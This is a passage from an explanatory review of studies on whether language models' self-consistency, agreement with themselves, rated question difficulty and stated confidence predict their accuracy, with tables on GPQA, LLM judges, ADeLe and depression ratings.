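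Agreement weakly predicted correctness in all twelve combinations of test group, model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows some of the GPQA results. The last column is calculated from Ding's rounded figures.

| Model | Most common answer right | Agreement of 80% or more | Right when agreement is 80% or more | Right when agreement is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
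| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% of entries | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 35% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than mini. On 77% of entries, at least 40 of its 50 answers were the same, and the repeated answer was wrong on 48% of those entries. High agreement was about 1.6 times as likely when mini was right as when it was wrong, but for GPT-4.1 this likelihood ratio was only 1.2. High agreement should therefore raise our confidence in GPT-4.1's answer only from 48% to 52%.

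Nobody recorded which exact model versions the course used. Ding later repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than mini, with the same accuracy, but the difference in how well agreement predicted correctness was small enough to be due to chance. In a further check of three Claude models, with ten answers per question, agreement did not become steadily less predictive of correctness as consistency rose. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.44 for Claude Opus 4.7, the most consistent model, 0.74 for the less consistent Sonnet 4.6, and 0.29 for Haiku 4.5, the smallest.

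### Why the signal can fade

Agreement among a model's repeated answers can help separate right answers from wrong ones only if it varies from question to question. If a model gave the same answer 50 times out of 50 on every question, its agreement would not help predict which answers were right, however accurate the model was.

A model can approach that point without getting better at the questions. Suppose it is choosing between two answers and gives its favorite a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.7 on another, and that its 0.9 favorites are right more often. Now sharpen the probabilities by raising them to a power $k$ and rescaling them to sum to one:

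$$p' = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $k = 8$, both favorites have a probability above 0.998. The favorites haven't changed, so the most common answers are as accurate as before. But the model will now usually give 50 identical answers on both questions, so we can no longer tell which favorite was stronger. Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, has this effect. Ding suggests that post-training may do something similar by concentrating probability on one answer, though the study didn't test the cause.

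Agreement can also become a weaker signal because a model improves. Occasional slips disappear first, and the errors that remain are ones the model makes every time. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports this for an American law school admission test. GPT-5 answered 97.4% of 77 questions correctly, and a majority vote over five samples didn't change its score. The few errors that frontier models made were identical in all five samples. Nearly all of GPT-5's unanimous answers were right, a much better result than GPT-4.1's on GPQA, but for both models, looking for disagreement between samples would have missed most of the errors.

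### Stable preferences for wrong answers

Repeated samples come from the same model, so they can agree on a wrong answer because the model has a fixed preference for it. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from such a preference. For each question, they used other people's runs to estimate how often the model chose each wrong answer. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in real runs where the most common answer was wrong.

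For the GPT-4.1 models, stable preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five models with publicly available weights, they reproduced nearly all of it on both benchmarks. The sampling procedures differed between the two groups, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the models alone.

When a model has a stable preference for an answer, drawing more samples only measures that preference more precisely. For instance, if a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but the most common answer among 1,000 samples will almost never be right.

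Some of these preferences have little to do with an answer's content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and ran mini and GPT-4.1 again. Mini's most common answer had the same content in every arrangement for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, although D was correct for a quarter of the questions in the original order. A model can therefore answer "C" 50 times partly because of that option's position in the list.

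Other wrong answers recur when different people run the same model, and even across models from different companies. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong about 28% of the GPQA questions for every person who ran them, although only two or three people ran each question on average and a few of the official answers may be mistaken. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases. Their general preferences among wrong options would predict only about 5 matches, so even models from different companies don't make errors independently.

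### When there are many ways to be wrong

Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA for every model and prompt. Lewis's argument about witnesses may explain this. A model's errors will often coincide by chance on GPQA, where each question has only three wrong options, but less often on AIME, where each has 999.

Open-ended answers leave even more room for errors to differ. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested three versions of the idea that correct answers resemble one another:

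- A correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
- Correct answers are more similar to one another than incorrect answers are to one another.
- A correct answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than an incorrect answer is.

Only the last version is useful when we don't know which answers are correct. Xiao and colleagues used eight datasets covering question answering, summaries and database queries, and drew 30 answers per question at six temperatures. They mostly measured how similar two answers were by how many words they shared. On average, all three versions held on all eight datasets.

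They then used each answer's average similarity to the others as a confidence score. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of up to 0.85 on questions about a passage, 0.80 on trivia and 0.76 on database queries. Scores based on the model's own token probabilities reached 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62. Zhang and colleagues, who used newer models and harder questions, report AUCs from 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement.

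The models in the 2025 study were small or old for the time, and they made many varied mistakes. The pattern was weaker on two of the three database-query sets in a model that had extra training for that task. Xiao and colleagues think its wrong answers may have become less varied, the same problem GPT-4.1 had in Ding's data. Sampling at several temperatures strengthened the pattern because it made the answers more varied.

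### Repeatable ratings

A model's ratings have no answer key, so researchers usually compare them with people's ratings. For *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each score 300 short texts three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people also scored the texts. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, had written them in response to 100 questions and instructions.

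| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points |

The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them can't explain the judges' poor results. LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average, and for mathematics they had almost no correlation with people's (0.03). The more repeatable judge was less accurate, but with two judges that could easily be a coincidence. More importantly, a judge can be 97% repeatable and still have a correlation below 0.3 with people's scores. The judges also agreed more with each other (0.53) than either did with people.

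Repeatable ratings can also be good. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025), three GPT models rated 687 Italian and English metaphors, such as "Sarcasm is a knife", on one or more of three properties: how familiar they were, how easy to picture and how easy to understand. Ratings from two independent sessions were nearly the same, which is unsurprising because the researchers set the temperature to 0. The ratings also correlated moderately to strongly with people's.

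Some of the human ratings were online before the models' training ended, so the models could have learned them. The models' ratings also predicted how fast people responded to a metaphor and how strongly their brains reacted to it, about as well as human ratings did, and this is stronger evidence. The models agreed less with people on metaphors that rely on the senses or the body, which a high overall figure for stability would not have shown.

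In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested what happens when a judge is forced to be consistent. They had three models decide whether summaries were faithful to the original articles, and compared single runs with a majority vote over three runs and with runs that had random sampling turned off. Self-agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

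| Judge | Self-agreement | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off sampling made every judge perfectly repeatable but didn't make any of them more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts performance, though the losses were no larger than the usual variation between runs. Majority voting helped, presumably because it cancels some random errors. Across the models in the table, however, judges with higher self-agreement were more accurate.

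### Whether more consistent models are better

The best result for consistency comes from Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*. An Elo score ranks models by how often people prefer their answers to those of other models. Ramaswamy and colleagues had 24 models act as judges of 2,800 pairs of answers, written by 35 models in 140 pairings. If a judge prefers one model in a share $p$ of its contests against another, the judge's consistency is

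$$1 - 4\,\overline{p(1-p)}$$

where the bar denotes an average over the pairings. A judge that always prefers the same model in each pairing scores 1, and one that splits its verdicts evenly scores 0. For a single pairing in which the judge prefers one model in 18 of 20 contests, $p$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.64.

The judges' consistency correlated at 0.91 with their Elo scores, which come from people's opinions of the answers the judges write. But the judges fell into three clusters, and within the best-performing one the correlation was only 0.12. Consistency was therefore useful for distinguishing strong models from weak ones, but not for ranking the strong ones.

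This kind of consistency also differs from giving the same answer twice. Each contest involves a new question, and the better model won't write the better answer every time, so a perfect judge would score below 1. A judge that always chose the longer answer could score highly if some models usually write more than others. The correlation suggests that this wasn't the main reason these judges scored highly, but the formula can't rule it out for a new judge.

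*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes correctness in its consistency score. Its 544 prompts are easy for people (one asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them) and come in families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeats and versions. Across all 18 models, the rate of succeeding at least once in four tries was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the rate of succeeding in all four.

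A model that always gave the same wrong answer would score zero on this measure, so the exam can't show whether stable answers are more often right. It does show how far a single try can overstate a model's dependability. Four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed 89% of the time. This is close to what the best models achieved, so their errors seem scattered across families instead of concentrated in a few that they always fail. But we can't tell from the combined score whether a model fails a given prompt at random or fails one version of it every time. If we repeated the same prompt, only random failures would show up as changes in the answer.

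### Rewording philosophical arguments

If consistency indicated competence, it would be most useful for questions whose answers nobody can grade. *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* (LMCA) is a benchmark for judging arguments about such questions in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that experts who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often still agree on whether an objection to it is any good. Each item pairs a text that takes a position with a critique of that text. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on properties such as clarity, correctness and how central the point it attacks is to the text, then give it an overall rating.

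The text in one item is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Experts rated it 0 to 0.05 overall, because the premise is only about what she believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. Another critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, and the experts rated that one 0.95 to 1.

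According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the benchmark now has 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, with 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is currently the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', and the benchmark's creators estimate that the highest achievable correlation is about 0.85. Cooper and colleagues warn that in their earlier version of 951 critiques, the long ones they wrote themselves were almost always strong, while model-written ones were disproportionately weak. A model could therefore score fairly well by responding to length or style rather than to the strength of a critique.

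Oesterheld used LMCA to test whether judges that are more consistent across rewordings are also better judges. The error measure compares critiques of the same text in pairs. The error for a pair is zero if the model ranks the two critiques in the same order as the expert, and otherwise it is the difference between the expert's ratings. Reversing critiques that the expert rated 0.9 and 0.2 would give an error of 0.7.

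For consistency, Oesterheld approved 398 slightly reworded critiques and had models rate each version 20 to 40 times. We want to know the squared difference between a model's true average ratings of the two versions. Simply squaring the difference between the sample averages gives too high a figure, because chance alone makes the averages differ. The unbiased estimate subtracts the expected effect of chance:

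$$(\bar x - \bar y)^2 - \frac{s_x^2 + s_y^2}{n}$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average ratings of the two versions, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their sample variances, and $n$ is the number of ratings of each. Suppose the true average of both versions is 0.5 and single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 20 ratings of each version, the uncorrected figure would average 0.004 even though rewording has no effect. The subtraction removes this bias.

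A model could still look consistent by giving every critique almost the same rating, so Oesterheld divides the result by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. If rewording shifts one model's ratings by 0.02 and another's by 0.10, and their ratings of different critiques have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.30, the normalized figures are 1 and 0.11. By this measure the second model is much more consistent, even though its ratings shifted more. Oesterheld notes that the measure is still flawed because a model can improve its figure by giving many ratings of exactly 0 or 1.

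The table shows how inconsistency correlated with error. A positive figure means that the more consistent judges were better.

| What varied | Number compared | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 32 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Prompt and temperature, GPT-5 Nano | 116 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku 3 | 105 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The first row leaves out a Qwen model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it halves the ordinary correlation from 0.38 to 0.19 but barely changes the rank correlation. Even with a correlation of 0.38, differences in consistency account for only about 14% of the variation in error. General ability could also explain the relation, as it could for the logical checks.

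GPT-4.1 Nano was one of the most consistent models in Cooper and colleagues' results, yet it ranked critiques no better than random ratings would. The consistency measure corrects for giving everything the same rating, so Nano's ratings must have varied with something that survives rewording. That could have been the length of the critique, which a light rewording hardly changes. It could also have been the topic, since rating by topic wouldn't help Nano rank critiques of the same text, and the error measure compares only those. In either case, a surface association would look like a stable judgment.

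Comparing prompts for a single model is more practical, since it tests whether we can find a better way of using a model by looking for one that makes it consistent. Oesterheld considers this comparison more important because it is a crude stand-in for training a model to be consistent. It also keeps the model's general ability fixed. Temperature probably doesn't explain the result for GPT-5 Nano, since it had no significant relation to either consistency or error.

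With about 100 settings for each model, the difference between 0.24 and 0.03 could be due to chance. Oesterheld couldn't collect more data on Haiku 3 because Anthropic had retired it. The measurements for GPT-5 Nano were also so noisy that nearly all the settings' confidence intervals overlapped. Noise tends to weaken a correlation, so the true relation may be stronger. If the correlation is 0.24 and both measures follow a bell curve, choosing the most consistent of 116 settings would on average reduce error by about 0.6 standard deviations. Choosing the setting with the lowest measured error would reduce it by about 2.6, but that requires the expert ratings that consistency was supposed to replace.

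## Complexity ratings, uncertainty and actual errors

We can check complexity ratings of exam questions without experts' opinions, by having models answer the questions and counting their mistakes. But "uncertainty" can mean a model's stated confidence, how spread out its answers are, or how often it is wrong, and a rating can match one of these without matching the others.

### Stated uncertainty, spread and error

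*Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025) compared eight measures of uncertainty on 38 survey questions that have no correct answer. Researchers can measure a model's stated confidence and the spread of its answers on such questions, but the model has no error rate on them.

The usual measure of spread is entropy. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to options A, B, C and D. The entropy is

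$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 3 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94$$

With four options, entropy ranges from 0, when one option has all the probability, to $\ln 4 = 1.39$, when all four are equally likely. The last column of the table shows how often the model's most probable option would be wrong if its probabilities were accurate.

| Probabilities of the four options | Entropy | Chance that the favorite is wrong |
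|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 3% |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 30% |
| 0.50, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.24 | 50% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 75% |

So even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities can have higher entropy on a question it is less likely to get wrong. Real models' probabilities are also often inaccurate. Entropy doesn't depend on which option is correct, so a model that gives 0.97 to a wrong answer still has an entropy of 0.17.

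Entropy also depends on which tokens the calculation includes. A model that always chooses B but is equally likely to begin its reply with "B" or "The" has an entropy of 0.69 over the whole vocabulary. Moore and colleagues also calculated entropy over the option labels alone, which leaves out most of this uncertainty about format.

### A judge's ratings and the answers' entropy

In a March 2025 study, Sychev and colleagues had Phi-4, Mistral Small and several sizes of Qwen answer the questions, and calculated entropy over the whole vocabulary. They had a different model, Mistral Large, rate complexity. They instructed it to explain its reasoning without answering the question, then give a number from 0 (high school or easier) to 1 (postgraduate). In another version, it chose a named level of education.

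Neither version predicted errors. The AUC was 0.49, about what random ratings would get. This may be because the scale measures the level at which people study a topic. A postgraduate question may ask for a definition that appears in hundreds of textbooks, while a high school question may require a calculation that the model can't do without writing it out.

Entropy did better, though how much better depended on the model and the subject. The table gives the AUC for predicting each model's own errors.

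| Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral Small | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Few reasoning steps | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Many reasoning steps | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Sychev and colleagues attribute the difference between biology and mathematics to the amount of reasoning each requires. In their view, entropy mainly reflects missing knowledge. A model that hasn't learned which organ produces a hormone may spread its probability over several options. But if it applies the wrong formula to a mathematics problem, it may put most of its probability on one wrong number.

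The reasoning labels also came from Mistral Large, and they support this explanation only weakly. For Phi-4, the gap between biology and mathematics is 0.18, but the gap between questions with few and many reasoning steps is only 0.06. Law questions seldom require calculation, yet Phi-4's entropy did not predict its errors on them. Either Mistral Large's labels are poor or the subjects differ in other ways that matter more.

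A model's entropy can also rank its errors well without its probabilities being accurate. Of the four models, Qwen 72B had the entropy that ranked errors best, but the much smaller Qwen 1.5B was better calibrated, meaning its certainty was closer to its actual accuracy. All four models were overconfident when their entropy was low.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

A judge that correctly rates how hard questions are for people might still fail to predict a model's errors. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined difficulty for people and for models. They gave 21 models more than 4,000 questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. Students had already answered all of these questions. The models estimated each question's difficulty with the correct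 answer in view, and in separate runs they tried to answer it.

The models' estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with difficulty for students. The average was highest for SAT mathematics (0.41) and lowest for medicine (0.13). GPT-4.1 did best overall, at 0.44, and GPT-5 reached only 0.34, although it answered more questions correctly. The models, especially the stronger ones, agreed with one another more than with the students. Someone who saw only the models' estimates might have taken this agreement as evidence that the estimates were accurate for students.

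Li and colleagues then compared each model's estimates with its own errors. The average AUC was 0.56, and GPT-5's was the highest at 0.67. They call this "metacognitive blindness", but the test doesn't fully establish that, because the models were asked to estimate difficulty for students and could see the answers. A model might be able to predict that it would have trouble with a question students find easy, but its estimate of the difficulty for students would not need to reflect that.

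Even perfect estimates of how hard the questions were for students would have predicted the models' errors poorly. Li and colleagues calculated how hard each question was for the whole group of models, and this correlated with difficulty for students at only 0.13 to 0.39, depending on the exam. More than 90% of the models could answer 70% of the medical questions that students found hardest.

Other tasks show a similar gap. *Spelling Bee* is a *New York Times* puzzle in which players make words from a few letters. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used results from 10,000 players per puzzle and found rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between difficulty for human players and the rate at which models missed words. In short-answer grading, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable relation between how well human graders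 agreed with one another on a question and how well models agreed with the humans.

Models seem to have information about what people find difficult. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models. These probes predict a label from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. For problems from a mathematics competition, their predictions correlated with human difficulty labels at about 0.88. Probes trained to predict difficulty as measured by models' own performance did much worse. This difference is what we'd expect if models had learned which problems people find hard without learning which ones the models themselves get wrong. We can't compare 0.88 directly with the correlations for printed estimates, because the probes were trained on human labels and the problems were different.

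*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) comes closer to the case of the 100 questions. Models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam from 1 to 10, in a separate run and without solving them. The study sorted the task-model pairs into four groups by rating. Accuracy was about 67% in each of the two easiest groups, 59% in the next and 38% in the hardest. If the groups are equal in size, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62. The ratings were informative almost only at the top of the scale, so a 9 was a useful warning, but the difference between a 2 and a 4 meant little. The groups also combine different models, so part of the pattern could come from weaker models giving higher ratings.

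### Predicting other models' errors

The best results for rated difficulty come from ADeLe, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026). They had GPT-4o rate each question's demands on 18 scales instead of giving it a single difficulty rating. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it.

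Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a description and three examples for every level. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved without her knowledge might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. The levels are meant to have fixed meanings. At level 3, for instance, a group of about 1,000 people should almost certainly include someone who can answer. A nineteenth rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

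GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. Their agreement before the discussion averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and random ratings would get about 0. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86. The index measures how close the ratings of an item are, so raters who gave every question a 3 would also score 1, which makes agreement a less demanding test than the predictions.

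Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on all the questions. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They tested it on new questions from the same tasks, on new tasks and on entirely new benchmarks. The table shows average AUCs, with more weight given to more accurate models.

| Information given to the program | Same tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
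|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All except unusualness, length and guessing | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One difficulty rating from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

They also trained two programs to predict success from the text of the questions. The first used only the average of each question's word vectors, which leaves out word order. Its AUC was 0.81 on the same tasks and 0.74 on new ones. The second, a language model with eight billion parameters, reached 0.84 and 0.79. On new tasks, predictions based on the ratings had a slightly higher AUC than this language model's and were much better calibrated. Their predicted chances of success were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the language model.

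A correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and a Llama model's errors is stronger evidence than a correlation between two of GPT-4o's own ratings, because one impression of a question can produce both ratings but can't cause Llama to get the question wrong. The ratings can predict Llama's errors only if they contain information about the question that affects how another model performs on it.

GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models, and its errors were the easiest to predict, with an AUC of 0.88. They were still the easiest to predict, with almost the same AUC, when Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3. This suggests that the result wasn't due to GPT-4o rating questions as demanding when it couldn't answer them. Across all 15 models, DeepSeek-V3's ratings predicted errors about as well as GPT-4o's (AUC 0.835 compared with 0.838). Ratings from a much smaller Llama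 model, which agreed less with the human raters, reached 0.80.

Accurate predictions don't show that the ratings track the properties they are named for. A bag of words, which doesn't represent what the question asks, gets 0.81 on familiar tasks, so surface associations can be enough for fairly accurate predictions when the program has already seen similar questions. The comparison on new tasks is a better test, because links between particular words and errors are less likely to carry over. The ratings kept more of their predictive power on those tasks than the word vectors did.

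The random forest also learns from a model's errors how to use each rating. If high ratings for "logical reasoning" really reflected long questions, they could still help it predict errors. Zhou and colleagues tried a simpler method that leaves less room for this. They defined a model's ability on a scale as, roughly, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. The method turns the gap between ability $a$ and demand $d$ into a chance of success:

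$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. This formula gives it a 79% chance of answering correctly at level 3 and a 33% chance at level 5. Combining the results for all the scales with the chance of a lucky guess gave an AUC of 0.76. A higher rating can only lower the predicted chance of success, so higher ratings must mostly go with more errors. But the abilities came from the same test results, and the method doesn't establish what each separate scale measures.

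The last row of the table may be the most relevant to the case of the 100 questions. GPT-4o's answers to "how difficult do you think this question is?" predicted other models' errors with an AUC of 0.73, while the complexity ratings in Sychev and colleagues' study did no better than chance. The range of questions probably explains part of the difference. ADeLe includes both simple date arithmetic and competition mathematics, and it's easier to tell which of two questions a model will miss when they differ that much. The studies also used different judges, and one asked about difficulty while the other asked about level of education, so we can't say how much each factor contributed.

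### Stated confidence and rated effort

None of these ratings measured a model's confidence in its own answer. In the CoherenceBench test with two-step questions, a Qwen model's stated confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence more broadly, with 12 models and 38 tasks, from coding to recognizing emotions. After answering a question, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to its goals and, finally, confidence.

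Confidence was too high for models of all sizes and was seldom the best predictor of errors. The best of the seven ratings had an average AUC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but the best rating was usually effort or ability. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best on recall tasks.

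Rated effort is close to rated complexity, so a model's complexity ratings might predict its errors better than its uncertainty ratings do. But the model rated effort with its own answer in view, so a high rating may partly reflect a long answer. When the model rates complexity in a separate run, it can't see that answer or use its length.

For most models, the seven ratings also formed two groups, one for competence and one for feelings, much as psychological theory predicts. But the ratings of feelings did little to predict errors, and a simple average of all seven ratings predicted them less well than confidence alone, with an AUC 0.07 to 0.12 lower. The pattern among the ratings was therefore not evidence that each of them carried useful information about errors.

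*Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's stated confidence with the chance of a correct answer implied by its ability and the question's difficulty. The paper calculates that chance with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing that uses the same formula as the ADeLe example. A language model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly. If its stated confidence is 95%, it is overconfident by 22 points, even if its answer is correct.

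Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on medical questions. Giving the models information about each question's difficulty, together with a procedure for reasoning about it, improved their self-assessments without changing their ability. This suggests that the models had not fully accounted for difficulty when they stated their confidence, though the reasoning procedure may explain part of the improvement.

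### From complexity to uncertainty to error

It is tempting to join these results into a chain: complex questions get high uncertainty ratings, uncertain answers are more often wrong, and so complex questions are more often wrong. Correlations don't combine this way. If complexity ratings correlate with uncertainty ratings at $r_1$, and uncertainty ratings correlate with errors at $r_2$, then the correlation between complexity ratings and errors can lie anywhere in the range

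$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With $r_1 = 0.70$ and $r_2 = 0.25$, the third correlation can be anywhere from −0.52 to 0.87. It is guaranteed to be positive only if $r_1^2 + r_2^2$ exceeds 1, which requires $r_2$ above 0.71 when $r_1 = 0.70$. We therefore have to measure each correlation directly.

The link between rated difficulty and error is fairly strong across very different tasks, weak within a single exam and absent in Sychev and colleagues' data. Answer entropy predicts errors well for some models and subjects and hardly at all for others. Stated confidence is too high, and although it gives some information about errors, it is often less useful than rated effort.

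The link between rated complexity and stated uncertainty, which makes the 100 questions look coherent, has the least direct evidence. Sychev and colleagues measured entropy instead of stated uncertainty, and their complexity ratings came from another model. ADeLe has no uncertainty ratings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected ratings of both effort and confidence, but only after the model had answered.

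A better test would have one model rate complexity and uncertainty in separate runs and then answer the same questions many times. Among questions with the same complexity rating, those with higher uncertainty ratings should have higher error rates. If they don't, the uncertainty rating is only a second complexity rating. Bhattacharyya and colleagues made a similar comparison in reverse, starting with confidence, and found that adding effort improved the prediction of errors for every model. To test whether stated uncertainty adds anything, we would have to start with complexity and then add uncertainty.

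## Ratings of several properties checked against people

Unlike exam questions, properties such as the severity of someone's depression or the quality of an essay have no answer key, so the best outside measure is usually people's judgment. Several studies have compared models' ratings with people's, which lets us check whether the ratings that fit together best are also the closest to people's.

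### 880 raters of depression

Lin used interviews with 189 adults. Before the interview, each participant completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on how often eight symptoms, such as poor sleep and low energy, occurred in the past two weeks. Each symptom scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen for depression. Language models then read the transcripts and rated the same eight symptoms.

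Lin chose 11 open models, the largest with 21 billion parameters, and treated each combination of model and settings as a separate rater. The settings were the instruction (five versions), the answer format (digits, letters, or letters in reverse order), the input (the whole conversation or only the participant's words), and the scoring method (the most likely answer or a probability-weighted average). Of the 880 raters, 660 rated the eight symptoms separately and the rest gave one overall total.

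The models rated each symptom in its own prompt, so they couldn't copy their earlier answers. The eight ratings were still highly consistent with one another, with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91. Some of this consistency is legitimate, since the symptoms of depression tend to occur together. To test validity, Lin calculated how well each rater's scores separated participants with a positive screen from those without. This measure, the AUC, ranged from 0.34, which is worse than guessing, to 0.88 across all 880 raters, with a median of 0.75.

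Across all raters, alpha did not predict AUC. The rank correlation was 0.02, and it was −0.06 when Lin ran the same analysis on 86 new interviews. But among raters built from the same model, those with a higher alpha tended to have a higher AUC. The median correlation within models was 0.51, and 0.34 in the new interviews.

An invented example shows how both results can hold at once:

| Rater | Alpha | AUC |
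|---|---|---|
| Model A, digits | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Model A, letters | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Model B, digits | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Model B, letters | 0.82 | 0.75 |

For each model, the format with the higher alpha also has the higher AUC. But Model A has the higher alphas while Model B has the higher AUCs, and the correlation between alpha and AUC across all four raters is exactly zero.

Lin attributes the result across raters to halo, which raises alpha whether or not the overall impression is right. The models' impressions differed greatly in quality, with a median AUC of 0.59 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.85 for the largest. Within one model, the impression probably stays much the same, and the format affects how clearly the answers express it. A confusing format adds noise to all eight ratings, which lowers both alpha and AUC. The median AUCs for the three formats fit this account, at 0.78 for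 digits, 0.71 for letters and 0.66 for reversed letters. So alpha may help us choose between prompts for one model, but not between models.

Agreement across instructions was more informative. The five instructions were to complete the questionnaire on the participant's behalf, to rate as an experienced psychiatrist, to answer as the participant would, to count only symptoms the participant explicitly reported, and to use indirect cues such as tone. This is a harder test than light rewording because some of the instructions set different tasks. For each rater, Lin averaged the correlations between its total scores and those the same model gave under the other four instructions. This average correlated with AUC at 0.71 across raters and 0.67 within models. In the new interviews, the corresponding correlations were 0.67 and 0.59.

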